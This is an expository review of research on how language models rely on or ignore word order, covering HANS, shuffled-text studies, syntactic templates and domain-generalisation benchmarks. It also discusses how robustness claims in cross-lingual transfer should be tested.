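In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built an English test called HANS from pairs like this. They suspected that models learn the word-counting rule from MNLI, a standard natural language inference dataset with about 393,000 training pairs. In 2,419 of those pairs, the second sentence uses only words from the first. The rule is right for 2,158 of them (89%), where the second sentence does follow from the first. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the first sentence only, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn a separate negation rule for those and still ignore word order.

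HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs of three kinds. In the overlap pairs, the second sentence reuses words from the first. In the subsequence pairs, the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, such as "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". In the constituent pairs, it is a complete clause from the first, such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept". The word-counting rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs of each kind. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either direction, so a model cannot rely on plausibility as it could with "dog bites man".

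The table shows the percentage of correct answers from models trained on MNLI. Guessing would give 50% on HANS.

| Model | MNLI | Rule right: overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Rule wrong: overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words model | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| LSTM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

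A bag-of-words model receives the words of a sentence without their order, so it cannot distinguish "The doctor visited the actor" from "The actor visited the doctor." BERT receives the order but still got every pair with a swapped subject and object wrong. The difficulty of the sentences does not explain this, since crowd workers scored 75% where the shortcut gave the right answer and 77% where it gave the wrong one, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

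BERT probably had the information it needed. Earlier work had found that it handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that training on MNLI did too little to make it use this information for inference. When they added 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's scores rose to 100% on all three kinds of pairs. The bag-of-words model reached only 26% on the overlap pairs where the rule is wrong.

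BERT could have learned the templates behind the added pairs instead of a general lesson about order. However, it scored 100% on subject-object swaps even when the added data contained none, which suggests some generalisation. But when the added data contained only passives with one answer, "yes" or "no", BERT gave that answer to every passive that should have had the other.

Small models trained in the ordinary way still have this weakness. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT scored about 10% on the overlap pairs where the rule is wrong. A method that finds shortcuts and trains the model to rely on them less raised the score to 54%, which is close to chance, but results varied widely between runs.

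*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested large language models on HANS pairs. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 rejected all the false overlap pairs, but only 73.5% of the false subsequence pairs and 80% of the false constituent pairs. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 rejected 42%, 6% and 1% of these, respectively. Adding three labelled MNLI pairs to the prompt made some models worse. GPT-3.5's score on the false overlap pairs fell from 83.8% to 38.7%, while its score on the true ones rose from 69.5% to 93.3%. The examples may have encouraged the model to count shared words, or they may just have made it answer "yes" more often.

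### Shuffling the test sentences

While HANS uses word order to change the right answer, other tests shuffle the words and check whether the model's answer stays the same. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) gave MNLI-trained models 100 shuffled versions of each test pair, with every word in both sentences moved from its original place.

RoBERTa labelled 90.6% of the normal pairs correctly. For 98.7% of the pairs, it gave the right label to at least one shuffled version. A model guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries, so this widely quoted figure is less striking than it looks. A more useful figure is that, for the pairs RoBERTa got right in normal order, it also gave the right label to 70.7% of the shuffled versions on average. Random guessing would give about 33%, and a pure bag-of-words model would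 give 100%. RoBERTa is thus closer to ignoring order than to depending on it. An equivalent test in Chinese gave 72.6%.

Two experts labelled 200 shuffled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. The team had selected only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so the comparison exaggerates RoBERTa's advantage over people.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, extended the test to several tasks in the GLUE collection. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, kept only examples that the model had classified correctly, and shuffled one sentence in each. With two equally common answers, accuracy starts at 100% and would fall to 50% if the model could only guess. If p is the accuracy after shuffling, the sensitivity to word order is

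s = (100 − p) / (100 − 50)

A score of 0 means that shuffling changed nothing, and 1 means that it reduced the model to guessing.

| Task | Accuracy, words shuffled | Accuracy, two nouns swapped | Sensitivity to shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 71.8% | 0.99 |
| Does one text follow from another? | 75.7% | 85.9% | 0.49 |
| Are two questions duplicates? | 83.2% | 86.9% | 0.34 |
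| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 83.9% | 96.5% | 0.32 |
| Is a film review positive? | 84.0% | 97.8% | 0.32 |
| Does a passage answer the question? | 89.4% | 94.3% | 0.21 |

One question in the last task was how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions. RoBERTa gave the same answer, with 99% confidence, when the question was how long Apollo managed the Phillips missions.

Pham and colleagues also looked for the cues the models used instead of word order. In film reviews, the most influential word alone could predict at least 60% of the labels. For questions and passages, 15 of RoBERTa's 144 attention heads (separate attention operations within its layers) matched similar words in the two texts, regardless of position. Switching off these heads cut accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads cut it only to 97.0%.

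Current large models show the same differences between benchmarks. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight of them on MNLI and on ANLI, a harder inference collection whose authors asked people to write examples that fool strong models. They measured how much of its advantage over guessing a model keeps:

R = 100 · (s_changed − c) / (s_normal − c)

Here s is accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing. After shuffling, the four open-weight models kept 32% to 52% of their advantage over guessing on MNLI, but at most 27% on any part of ANLI. The same model can therefore seem fairly insensitive to order on one benchmark and dependent on it on another.

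The evidence suggests that the models did not recognise shuffled MNLI examples from their training data, even though the benchmark is old and widely copied. The open-weight models lost about as much accuracy on items whose source text appeared in a public training collection as on other items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also built 368 new items from recent Wikipedia text, using two other language models to write most of the second sentences. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their advantage on new items in the style of MNLI than on new items without its telltale cues. That test did not involve shuffling, but it supports their view that robustness to damaged text often depends more on the benchmark than on the model.

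Damaged text can also push a model towards one answer, which makes the model seem to have lost more information than it has. When nouns were removed from the text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI items. It kept 22% of its advantage when measured by raw accuracy, but 49% after a correction for this preference.

### Shuffling the pre-training text

The models in these tests had all learned from normal text. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) instead pre-trained RoBERTa on about 16 gigabytes of English with the words in each sentence shuffled, then fine-tuned it on normal sentences. This model scored only 3.3 points lower on average than one pre-trained on normal text. Even on PAWS, a paraphrase test built from sentence pairs with nearly the same words in different orders, it scored 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for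 the model pre-trained on normal text.

They concluded that pre-training helps mainly by teaching the model which words occur together. But the model could still learn word order during fine-tuning. When they also shuffled the fine-tuning sentences, accuracy on normal test sentences dropped noticeably on most tasks, including PAWS, but only slightly on identifying duplicate questions and matching questions with passages.

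The model pre-trained on shuffled text was also worse at grammar in ways that these tasks did not reveal. One test required choosing between singular and plural verbs in sentences with a misleading noun between the subject and the verb. The normal model chose the correct form in 91.2% of cases and the shuffled model in 59.0%, not far above guessing.

In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) examined the same models and found that shuffling had not removed all information about order. They trained a simple classifier to predict which of two words came first in a normal sentence from their vectors. It was right 80.4% of the time with the normal model, 71.8% with the shuffled model and 50.2% with a model that had no position encodings. Part of this result is expected, because the shuffled model was given normal sentences and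 its position encodings marked each word's place. The result shows that the model preserves the order of its input, but not that it had learned the rules of English word order.

Its position encodings had nevertheless learned something about distance, and Ravishankar and colleagues traced this to three sources:

- The earlier team had shuffled whole words before splitting them into pieces, so the pieces of a word stayed together in the right order.
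- In short sentences, shuffling often leaves some of the original neighbours side by side by chance.
- Short and long sentences tend to contain different words, so the words themselves give some information about where a sentence ends.

They confirmed the last of these with small models trained on randomly drawn words. The position encodings learned no pattern when all sentences drew from the same set of words, but they learned one when short and long sentences drew from different sets.

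They also tested harder tasks, such as WinoGrande, in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Without their order, the words do not show who did the explaining. The table compares the same three models on easier and harder tasks, using F1 for reading comprehension and accuracy for the rest.

| Task | Normal pre-training | Shuffled pre-training | No position encodings |
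|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 86.1 | 82.6 | 63.4 |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 94.5 | 89.7 | 57.2 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| Pronouns (WinoGrande) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| Reading comprehension (ReCoRD) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |

WinoGrande and ReCoRD were filtered to remove examples with easy cues, which may be why pre-training on shuffled text did more harm on these datasets. Fine-tuning on normal sentences did not make up for the loss.

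### Needing, using and encoding order

Results like these can lead to three claims, which need different evidence. One is that a model can do well on a benchmark without using word order. A good score from a system without access to order is enough to show this. The bag-of-words model's 72% on MNLI shows it for a large part of that benchmark. Such a score does not show how an ordinary model treats order.

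The best evidence that a model does not use order comes from pairs in which only the order decides the right answer, like the subject-object swaps in HANS. Shuffled sentences are weaker evidence because they have no clear meaning, and so no right answer. A model might use order in the normal sentence and fall back on the words when the order makes no sense. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) found that language models accept scrambled text more readily when order is less informative and they can recover it from the words. Swapping two nouns leaves a readable sentence, but it need not change the answer. For example, a positive film review usually stays positive.

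Tests that change word order only slightly are even less informative, because most of the order remains. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by only 0.6% after shuffling 5% of the words within a distance of five tokens.

How much word order matters also depends on the task. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested whether large models could extract the answer from written-out reasoning for competition mathematics problems. The models scored 62% to 90% when the words of the reasoning were shuffled, and at most 3% when random words replaced them. Finding an answer in finished reasoning may depend little on word order, even if producing the reasoning depends on it heavily.

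The strongest claim is that a model does not encode order, and this is mostly wrong for models with position encodings. Sinha and Parthasarathi's team trained RoBERTa to be uncertain about shuffled pairs. The share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffled version fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal pairs stayed at about 91%. The model had to tell shuffled text from normal text to do this. But a model can recognise shuffled text without using order to work out who visited whom, and the team did not test whether the training helped with that.

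Pham and colleagues found similar evidence when they tried to make RoBERTa more sensitive to word order. They first trained it to detect sentences with two swapped words, then fine-tuned it on each task. Its sensitivity to shuffling rose by roughly 50% to nearly 100%, but its average accuracy on normal text rose by only 1 point on inference and 0.1 on three other tasks, and fell by 0.3 on film reviews.

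In large models, too, information about word order can be present without having much influence. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared how four language models represent sentences. The overall similarity between representations reflected the sentences' syntax, but not whether the same person did the action. Some attention heads did capture who did what, so the information was available, but it affected similarity less than it affects people's judgements of similarity.

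The effect of order also grows through a model's layers. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared how pairs of models represent a set of sentences. The similarity score was 0.47 when both models received normal sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases, and 0.22 when one received scrambled sentences. Scrambling made almost no difference in the first layer.

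### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Large models can also rely too much on order within a single language. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of word classes that occur often in training data. "Where is Paris located?", for instance, has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If a template τ is much more common in one subject area d than in the data as a whole, it predicts that area:

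P(τ | d) ≫ P(τ)

A model can then learn to treat the template as a sign that the question is about geography, even when the words are about something else. For example, one model answered "France" to the nonsensical question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template.

To test this in a controlled experiment, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own template with deliberately neutral wording, such as "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They then tested facts about countries in templates for other kinds of fact, such as genres of creative works. Accuracy fell from 93% to 42% in the 1-billion-parameter model, from 92% to 51% in the 7-billion model, and from 94% to 40% in the 13-billion model.

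Accuracy stayed at 90% or more when key words in the familiar template were replaced with their opposites. Filling the template with random words of the right classes gave an accuracy of at most 24%, so the template alone was not enough for high accuracy.

They also looked for the effect in existing models, using prompts from a public collection of training instructions. The table shows accuracy when words in the prompts are replaced with synonyms.

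| Model | Sentiment of tweets: own template | Other template | Inference: own template | Other template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters | 85% | 48% | 61% | 46% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% | 33% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% | 44% | 21% |

These drops are weaker evidence than those in the controlled experiment. Shaib and colleagues could not see which templates had appeared with which data in the models' training, so they counted a template as learned if the model had answered correctly with it. Templates that had already worked would probably do better with synonyms too, even if the model had not associated the template with the subject. OLMo-2 is also the only one of the three models known to have been trained on these data. They suggest that Llama-4-Maverick's steady inference scores may reflect memorisation. They also report that such associations can make a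 model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### The shortcut depends on the shift

Either relying on word order or ignoring it can be the shortcut, depending on what changes between training and use. A rule tied to English order fails when the order changes but the grammatical relation stays the same, as with French adjectives. A rule that ignores order fails on tests like HANS, where the words stay the same but their roles change. English training data can reward both rules, so the same model may need to rely less on order for one test and more for another.

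Some word-order errors can show up in parsing but not in inference. An English-trained parser that takes the noun before the verb as the subject gets Hindi objects wrong. If a model made the same mistake on an inference pair whose second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, it would misread both sentences in the same way, so it would still represent the roles as different and correctly reject the pair. A model that only counts shared words would accept it. A model can therefore do well on inference in a new language while misreading its word order, which may be one reason why differences in order seem to harm inference less than parsing.

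Few studies have tested both kinds of failure together. HANS and most of the shuffling studies use only English, and Feldman and colleagues note that multilingual tests of sensitivity to word order remain rare. A method that makes a model less dependent on English order could help it parse Hindi but make it worse at handling swapped subjects and objects. A transfer score alone would not reveal that loss.

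## How claims of robustness are tested across domains and languages

Reducing a model's reliance on word order is one way to make its predictions invariant to something that changes between training and use. Researchers have tested invariance methods most thoroughly in image recognition, where what changes might be the drawing style or the camera. Each style or camera is a domain, and domain generalisation means training on several domains and testing on a new one. In cross-lingual transfer, each language is a domain, though often only one has labelled data.

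Papers that introduce an invariance method usually report a gain over plain training, which minimises the average loss on the training data. The gain may come from a larger network, more attempts at tuning, or settings chosen using the test domain. A fair test gives both methods the same starting model, data, tuning budget and rule for choosing settings. It also keeps the test domain out of those choices and repeats the training, because scores vary by chance.

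### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a test of robustness across domains, for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They compared plain training with eight other methods on seven image datasets. For each method and test domain they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

They chose among the 20 candidates by three different rules:

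- Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each training domain in turn, picks the settings that work best on the held-out domains, and retrains on all of them.
- Test-domain validation uses labelled examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not accept it as a valid benchmark result.

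The table shows average accuracy over the seven datasets. CORAL and MMD are two methods that make the representations of different domains statistically similar.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

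No method beat plain training by more than one point under any tuning rule, and the choice of rule mattered more than the choice of method. A paper comparing MMD tuned with the oracle against plain training tuned on the training domains would have reported a gain of 2.4 points, but the gain is only 0.5 points when both use the oracle.

The problem is clearest on the coloured digits that Arjovsky and colleagues had used to demonstrate invariant risk minimisation. With training-domain validation, their method averaged 51.8% and plain training 52.0%. With the oracle, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. The method can learn to ignore colour, but models that use colour score higher on held-out examples from the training domains, so validating on those examples selects the wrong settings. Similarly, models that rely on English word order can score higher on English development data.

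Plain training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. On one that mixes photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, for example, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, careful tuning and random changes to the training images, such as altered colours. They describe these changes as a way to remove features, so their baseline already had some invariance. The equivalent change for text is to shuffle the words of training sentences.

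### WILDS

Some of DomainBed's shifts are artificial. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, camera locations or users. A model that detects tumours in tissue slides scored 93.2% on the hospitals it was trained on and 70.3% on a new one.

CORAL, invariant risk minimisation and group distributionally robust optimisation mostly failed to improve on plain training and sometimes made results much worse. In recognising animals from new camera traps, plain training had an F1 of 31.0, CORAL 32.8 and invariant risk minimisation 15.1. The clear exception was a dataset of online comments, where the test groups were already present in training and the aim was to do well on the group where the model performed worst.

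Where the data allowed it, Koh and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture that included the test domain. This model did well there, so the test domain was not simply harder. In records of police stops in New York, by contrast, accuracy differed widely between racial groups and locations, but training specifically on the groups with the worst results did not improve their results, so the shift was not the cause. The upper bound in Deshpande and colleagues' experiments provides the same check for languages.

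### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

min_θ max_g E_g[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, ℓ is the loss on an input x with label y, and E_g is the average over group g. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) illustrates the difference this makes with two models. One has an error of 30% in every domain, while the other has an error of 0% in half of the domains and 50% in the rest. Plain training selects the second model because its average error is lower, at 25%, whereas group DRO selects the first because its error in the worst domain is 30% rather than 50%.

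The method needs a group label for every training example, but not for test examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied it to the inference dataset MNLI, where negation words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. They divided the examples into six groups, according to which of the three possible answers was correct and whether a negation word was present. The smallest group had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

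Group DRO at first barely improved BERT's accuracy on the worst group, which was 65.7% with plain training and 66.4% with group DRO. A large network can fit nearly every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and leaves no high-loss group for group DRO to prioritise. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, group DRO reached 77.7% on the worst group, while its overall accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 82.8% for plain training. Early stopping without group DRO gave only 66.0% on the worst group, so the gain did not come from regularisation alone.

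A later study, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), found that group DRO usually improved a biased model by a consistent margin, but by less than methods that correct a model using explanations of its decisions.

*FairDropout* (2025) points out that group labels are often expensive, but a researcher normally knows which language a sentence is in. In transfer, however, only English may have task labels, which leaves one group and makes group DRO the same as plain training. A researcher could group English sentences by whether adjectives come before or after their nouns, for example, but would have to know in advance which patterns change in the target language.

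Group DRO can fail even with labels in several languages. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) trained speech recognisers with each language as a group. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO raised the error rate of the worst-performing language in 7 of 14 settings and the average error rate in all 14. Because the training loss grows with the length of a recording, group DRO gave extra weight to Spanish, which had many long recordings, although Spanish was among the languages the model recognised best.

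Group DRO multiplies a group's weight q_g by exp(ηL_g) at each update, where L_g is the group's loss and η sets the speed, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. A group whose loss is always high ends up with nearly all the weight. Bartelds and colleagues changed the multiplier to

exp( ηL_g / (q_g + α) )

where α is a smoothing constant, so that a group's weight grows more slowly once it is large. They also computed the losses over batches of equal total duration. The new version lowered the worst language's error rate in every setting. In the best case, the character error rate for Cantonese fell from 97.2% to 51.4%. All the test languages were in the training data, so these results concern fairness between known languages and not zero-shot transfer.

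### Benchmark studies of 2025 and 2026

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the DomainBed exercise for models that combine inputs such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks to compare plain training with eight specialised methods, all with the same tuning. Their conclusion that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains is true of sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and plain training 65.6%. But it understates the gains on the other tasks, since the best method led by 4 to 6 points on videos of kitchen activities and by 8 points in diagnosing motor faults.

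These leads are somewhat inflated, because they belong to whichever of eight methods happened to do best on the test. No method was reliably good. One method, MBCD, came first for two of the four input combinations on the kitchen videos but last on motor faults, slightly below plain training.

*A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (Gupta and Sethi, 2026) tests a method that rescales a network's features by a learned number for each source domain. Across 384 training runs on four image datasets, the method averaged 1.61 points below plain training. Gupta and Sethi also ran its training procedure with the learned scaling and the additional loss terms switched off, which averaged 1.66 points below plain training. The deficit thus seems to come from incidental features of the procedure, such as how it groups images, though without the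 second comparison a reader would probably blame the scaling.

They did not claim that the method was worse, because their test treats the four datasets as the independent units. If a method has no effect, each dataset's difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. All four differences then have the same sign in 2 of 16 cases, so the p-value cannot be lower than 0.125, however many random seeds are run.

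Another recent approach gives the model information about the domain instead of hiding it. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) added a short description of the visual style, such as "an oil painting", to an image classifier's input. This beat plain training on pooled data in most comparisons, although the gains nearly vanished for the largest models. The equivalent for word order would be a parser that receives the current language's word-order convention as input.

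Robustness to one shift may also be a poor predictor of robustness to another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with up to 32 billion parameters on one inference dataset and tested them on seven others. One 30-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% on MNLI but 58.8% on HANS and 49.7% on the paraphrase test PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. The team then removed the part of each score that accuracy on the original dataset could predict. The remaining parts were positively correlated for some pairs of tests and negatively correlated for others, and the sign of the correlation for a given pair could differ between models.

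### What multilingual benchmarks measure

XTREME, released in 2020, became a standard test of cross-lingual transfer. It covers nine tasks in 40 languages, and for most tasks the model is trained on labelled English data and tested in the other languages. In 2021, XTREME-R extended this to ten tasks and 50 languages. XTREME-UP, released in 2023, covers 88 languages with little data and supplies some labelled examples in them, so it measures learning from few examples more than zero-shot transfer.

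Average scores on multi-task cross-lingual benchmarks are a poor measure of how well a model handles word order. They combine tagging, which depends considerably on word order, with tasks in which a model can often succeed by matching words. A method could therefore raise the average without changing how the model handles verb-final languages.

The individual datasets are still in use. In *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Ng, Rifandi and colleagues (2026) tested two multilingual models, XLM-R and mT5, on ten tasks. They trained a separate model on each source language.

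| Dataset | Task | Source languages | Target languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi1500 | Topic classification | 32 | 762 |
| SIB-200 | Topic classification | 176 | 185 |
| Universal Dependencies | Tagging and parsing | 73 | 147 |
| WikiANN | Named entity recognition | 55 | 144 |
| MasakhaNER | Named entity recognition | 19 | 19 |
| OPUS-100 | Translation | 38 | 87 |
| XNLI | Natural language inference | 15 | 15 |
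| XQuAD | Question answering | 12 | 12 |
| TyDiQA | Question answering | 9 | 9 |

The datasets with the most languages test topic classification, which hardly depends on word order. Universal Dependencies has by far the most useful coverage for testing the effects of word order.

Ng and colleagues also measured the cost of always using English as the source. If p* is the score from the best source language for a target and p is the score from the chosen one, the loss is

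100 · (p* − p) / p*

For parsing with XLM-R, using English as the source lost 35.8% on average, while choosing the source by a combination of six language distances lost 27.1%. In topic classification on SIB-200, using English lost only 13.0%, less than any of the selection methods. Most experiments on word order use English as the only source, which is a weak choice for parsing, and their results may not hold for a model trained on Hindi or Turkish.

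Many newer benchmarks, such as Global-MMLU, test generative models on exam questions in many languages without first training them on the task in one of those languages. These benchmarks can show that a model does worse in Hindi than in English, but not that it carried over a rule from English, because they have no source language.

### Choosing a checkpoint on English data

During fine-tuning, researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and later choose one to test. In zero-shot transfer, they usually choose the one that scores best on English development data. Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020) found in *Don't Use English Dev* that this makes results hard to reproduce. They fine-tuned mBERT ten times to classify English news by topic, changing only the random seed. The chosen checkpoints scored between 96.8% and 97.7% on English, but between 63.4% and 78.4% on French. In natural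 language inference, scores on Thai varied by 4.3 points.

Keung and colleagues also compared pairs of checkpoints to see whether English and target-language accuracy rose and fell together. The two moved in the same direction only 42% of the time for Japanese news and 35% for Turkish inference, so a higher English score more often accompanied a lower target-language score. The figure was also below 50% for Hindi, Swahili and Vietnamese. Growing reliance on English word order cannot fully explain these results, because Swahili and Vietnamese, unlike Japanese, Hindi and Turkish, do not put the verb last. Keung and colleagues believe the model gradually loses what it learned about other languages in pre-training.

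An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse a conclusion about word order. Two models save three checkpoints each.

| Training step | Ordinary model, English | Ordinary model, Hindi | Order-reduced model, English | Order-reduced model, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.8 | 61 | 95.2 | 58 |
| 2,000 | 96.4 | 58 | 95.7 | 59 |
| 3,000 | 96.6 | 54 | 95.9 | 59 |

When checkpoints are chosen on English data, the last one is selected for both models, and the order-reduced model leads by 5 points on Hindi. When they are chosen on Hindi data, the ordinary model leads 61 to 59. The order-reduced model's apparent advantage is that it declines less when training goes on too long, which may be useful but does not show that it handles Hindi word order better.

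Keung and colleagues recommend reporting both the usual score and an oracle score, which comes from a checkpoint chosen on target-language data. The oracle score uses target-language labels, so it is not a zero-shot result and cannot be compared fairly with a baseline tuned on English. Such a comparison is a real risk because the published natural language inference scores for XLM-R came from checkpoints chosen on all the target languages together.

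One compromise is to choose the checkpoint using a language other than the source and target. For a Hindi test, this could be Turkish, which also puts the verb last. The evidence from images is mixed. In WILDS, Koh and colleagues found that validating on separate domains worked at least as well as validating on held-out training data, but in DomainBed, leave-one-domain-out validation did worse. This may be because WILDS has many more domains. A single validation language could easily be unrepresentative.

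### Hiding the language from the model

One way to seek invariance across languages is to stop the encoder from revealing which language it is reading. The team behind the parser with unsigned distances tried this a year later. Ahmad, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-lingual Dependency Parsing with Unlabeled Auxiliary Languages*, trained a parser on labelled English and added unlabelled sentences from an auxiliary language, such as French or Russian. A classifier tries to tell from the encoder's output whether a sentence is English. The encoder learns to parse and to defeat the classifier at the same time, by minimising

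L = L_parse − λ L_language

where L_parse is the parsing loss, L_language is the classifier's loss, and λ sets the balance. The minus sign rewards the encoder when the classifier fails. The team chose λ on English data only.

With aligned word vectors, the average UAS over 29 languages rose from 65.92 to 66.40 with French as the auxiliary language and to 66.53 with Russian. With mBERT's vectors, it rose from 73.34 to 73.55 with French and to 73.88 with Russian. These averages include the auxiliary language and English, whose score fell slightly.

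As a control, Ahmad and colleagues trained a second parser on the same sentences, but its encoder helped the classifier identify the language instead of hiding it. With Russian, this parser scored 66.35, achieving 0.43 points of the 0.61-point gain. With French, it achieved 0.26 of the 0.48 points. Most of the improvement seems to come from seeing unlabelled text in another language or from having a second task, and only about 0.2 points from concealing the language.

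Even those 0.2 points are hard to interpret. After training, the team measured how well a new classifier could distinguish seven languages from the encoder's output. With Russian, the classifier was right 37% of the time for the encoder trained to hide the language and 61% for the other encoder. With French, the figures were 62% and 60%, so the first encoder hid the language no better than the second, yet its parser was still slightly better.

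The pattern of gains across languages is not clear evidence of a word-order effect either. With Russian as the auxiliary language and aligned word vectors, the order-reduced parser gained an average of 0.9 points on Arabic, Latin, Korean and Hindi, the four languages furthest from English, and 0.6 on the other 24. Reducing reliance on English word order should have helped an order-sensitive parser more. That parser gained 0.65 points over all 29 languages, but its average gain on the four distant ones was zero: it gained 1.9 in Arabic and lost 0.2 in Latin and 0.9 each in Korean and Hindi. An encoder can make languages harder to identify by blurring differences in their word vectors, which may leave its reliance on English word order unchanged.

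### Controls for a claim about word order

A higher average transfer score is compatible with many explanations. To attribute it to word order, a study needs several controls:

- **Source scores and scores by distance.** The gain should grow with distance, and English may lose a little, as with unsigned distances in parsing. A similar gain everywhere suggests a generally better model.
- **Several random seeds.** With a spread of 15 points between runs, as in French news classification, one run of each model proves nothing. Even in inference, gains of one or two points are within the usual variation.
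- **The worst language as well as the average.** Most test collections contain many European languages, so an average can rise while Japanese or Hindi gets worse.
- **No target data in tuning.** This covers the choice of checkpoint and of settings such as λ or the width of a convolution. Studies that use target-language trees or word classes should give the baseline the same information.
- **A regularisation baseline that leaves order untouched.** Dropout, early stopping or an unrelated extra task may bring much of the same gain.

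The last control most often changes the conclusion. In zero-shot translation, variational dropout brought nearly the same gain as weakening the link to word position. In parsing, an extra task with English word order brought part of the gain.

The number of distant languages tested limits how strongly the results can support a claim of robustness. By the reasoning that Gupta and Sethi applied to datasets, if a method improves all of n languages, the lowest possible p-value is 2/2ⁿ. This is 0.125 for four languages, 0.063 for five and 0.031 for six, so reaching the usual 5% level takes at least six distant languages, and with six, all must improve. Related languages such as Hindi and Urdu should not count as two. Many studies have only three or four targets far from English, so even improvement in all of them would be suggestive at best.

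### "Zero-shot" and pre-training

Aufrant's parser was zero-shot because it was trained only on English word classes. mBERT was pre-trained on plain text in most of the target languages, but not on parse trees or named-entity labels, so its results are zero-shot for the task but not for the language.

With current large models, even the narrower claim is uncertain. They are trained on much of the public internet, where Universal Dependencies treebanks and many test sets are available. A model might therefore have been trained on Hindi trees, or on the test sentences and their answers. Instruction data may also contain the same task in dozens of languages. Open training data only partly solves the problem. Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether OLMo-2, whose training data are public, had been trained on their test sets, because searching so much text was too difficult and indirect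 tests were mostly inconclusive.

This difficulty also arises in image research, where *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that leaked data often compromise tests of large pre-trained models. It also says that forcing such a model to be invariant could make it forget useful features learned from varied domains. For a language model, these could include knowledge of Hindi or Japanese word order.

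One way to avoid contamination is to test on languages that cannot have been in the training data. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used formal languages, which are sets of strings generated by exact rules, partly for this reason. Models learned one such language and were tested on five others at increasing distances from it. They did well only on the nearest, whether they had learned by fine-tuning or from examples in the prompt. However, these strings have no meaning, so a model has no other cue to use when the order changes.

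Researchers can change the word order of a natural language while keeping the meaning of its sentences, and they can create a new order after a model's training has ended. If the original sentences are also new to the model, it cannot have memorised the answers. However, it may have learned similar word orders from other languages. A model trained on Hindi, Japanese and Turkish may handle verb-final English well because of that training, and an experiment that changes only the fine-tuning cannot separate this influence from the effect of the method being tested.
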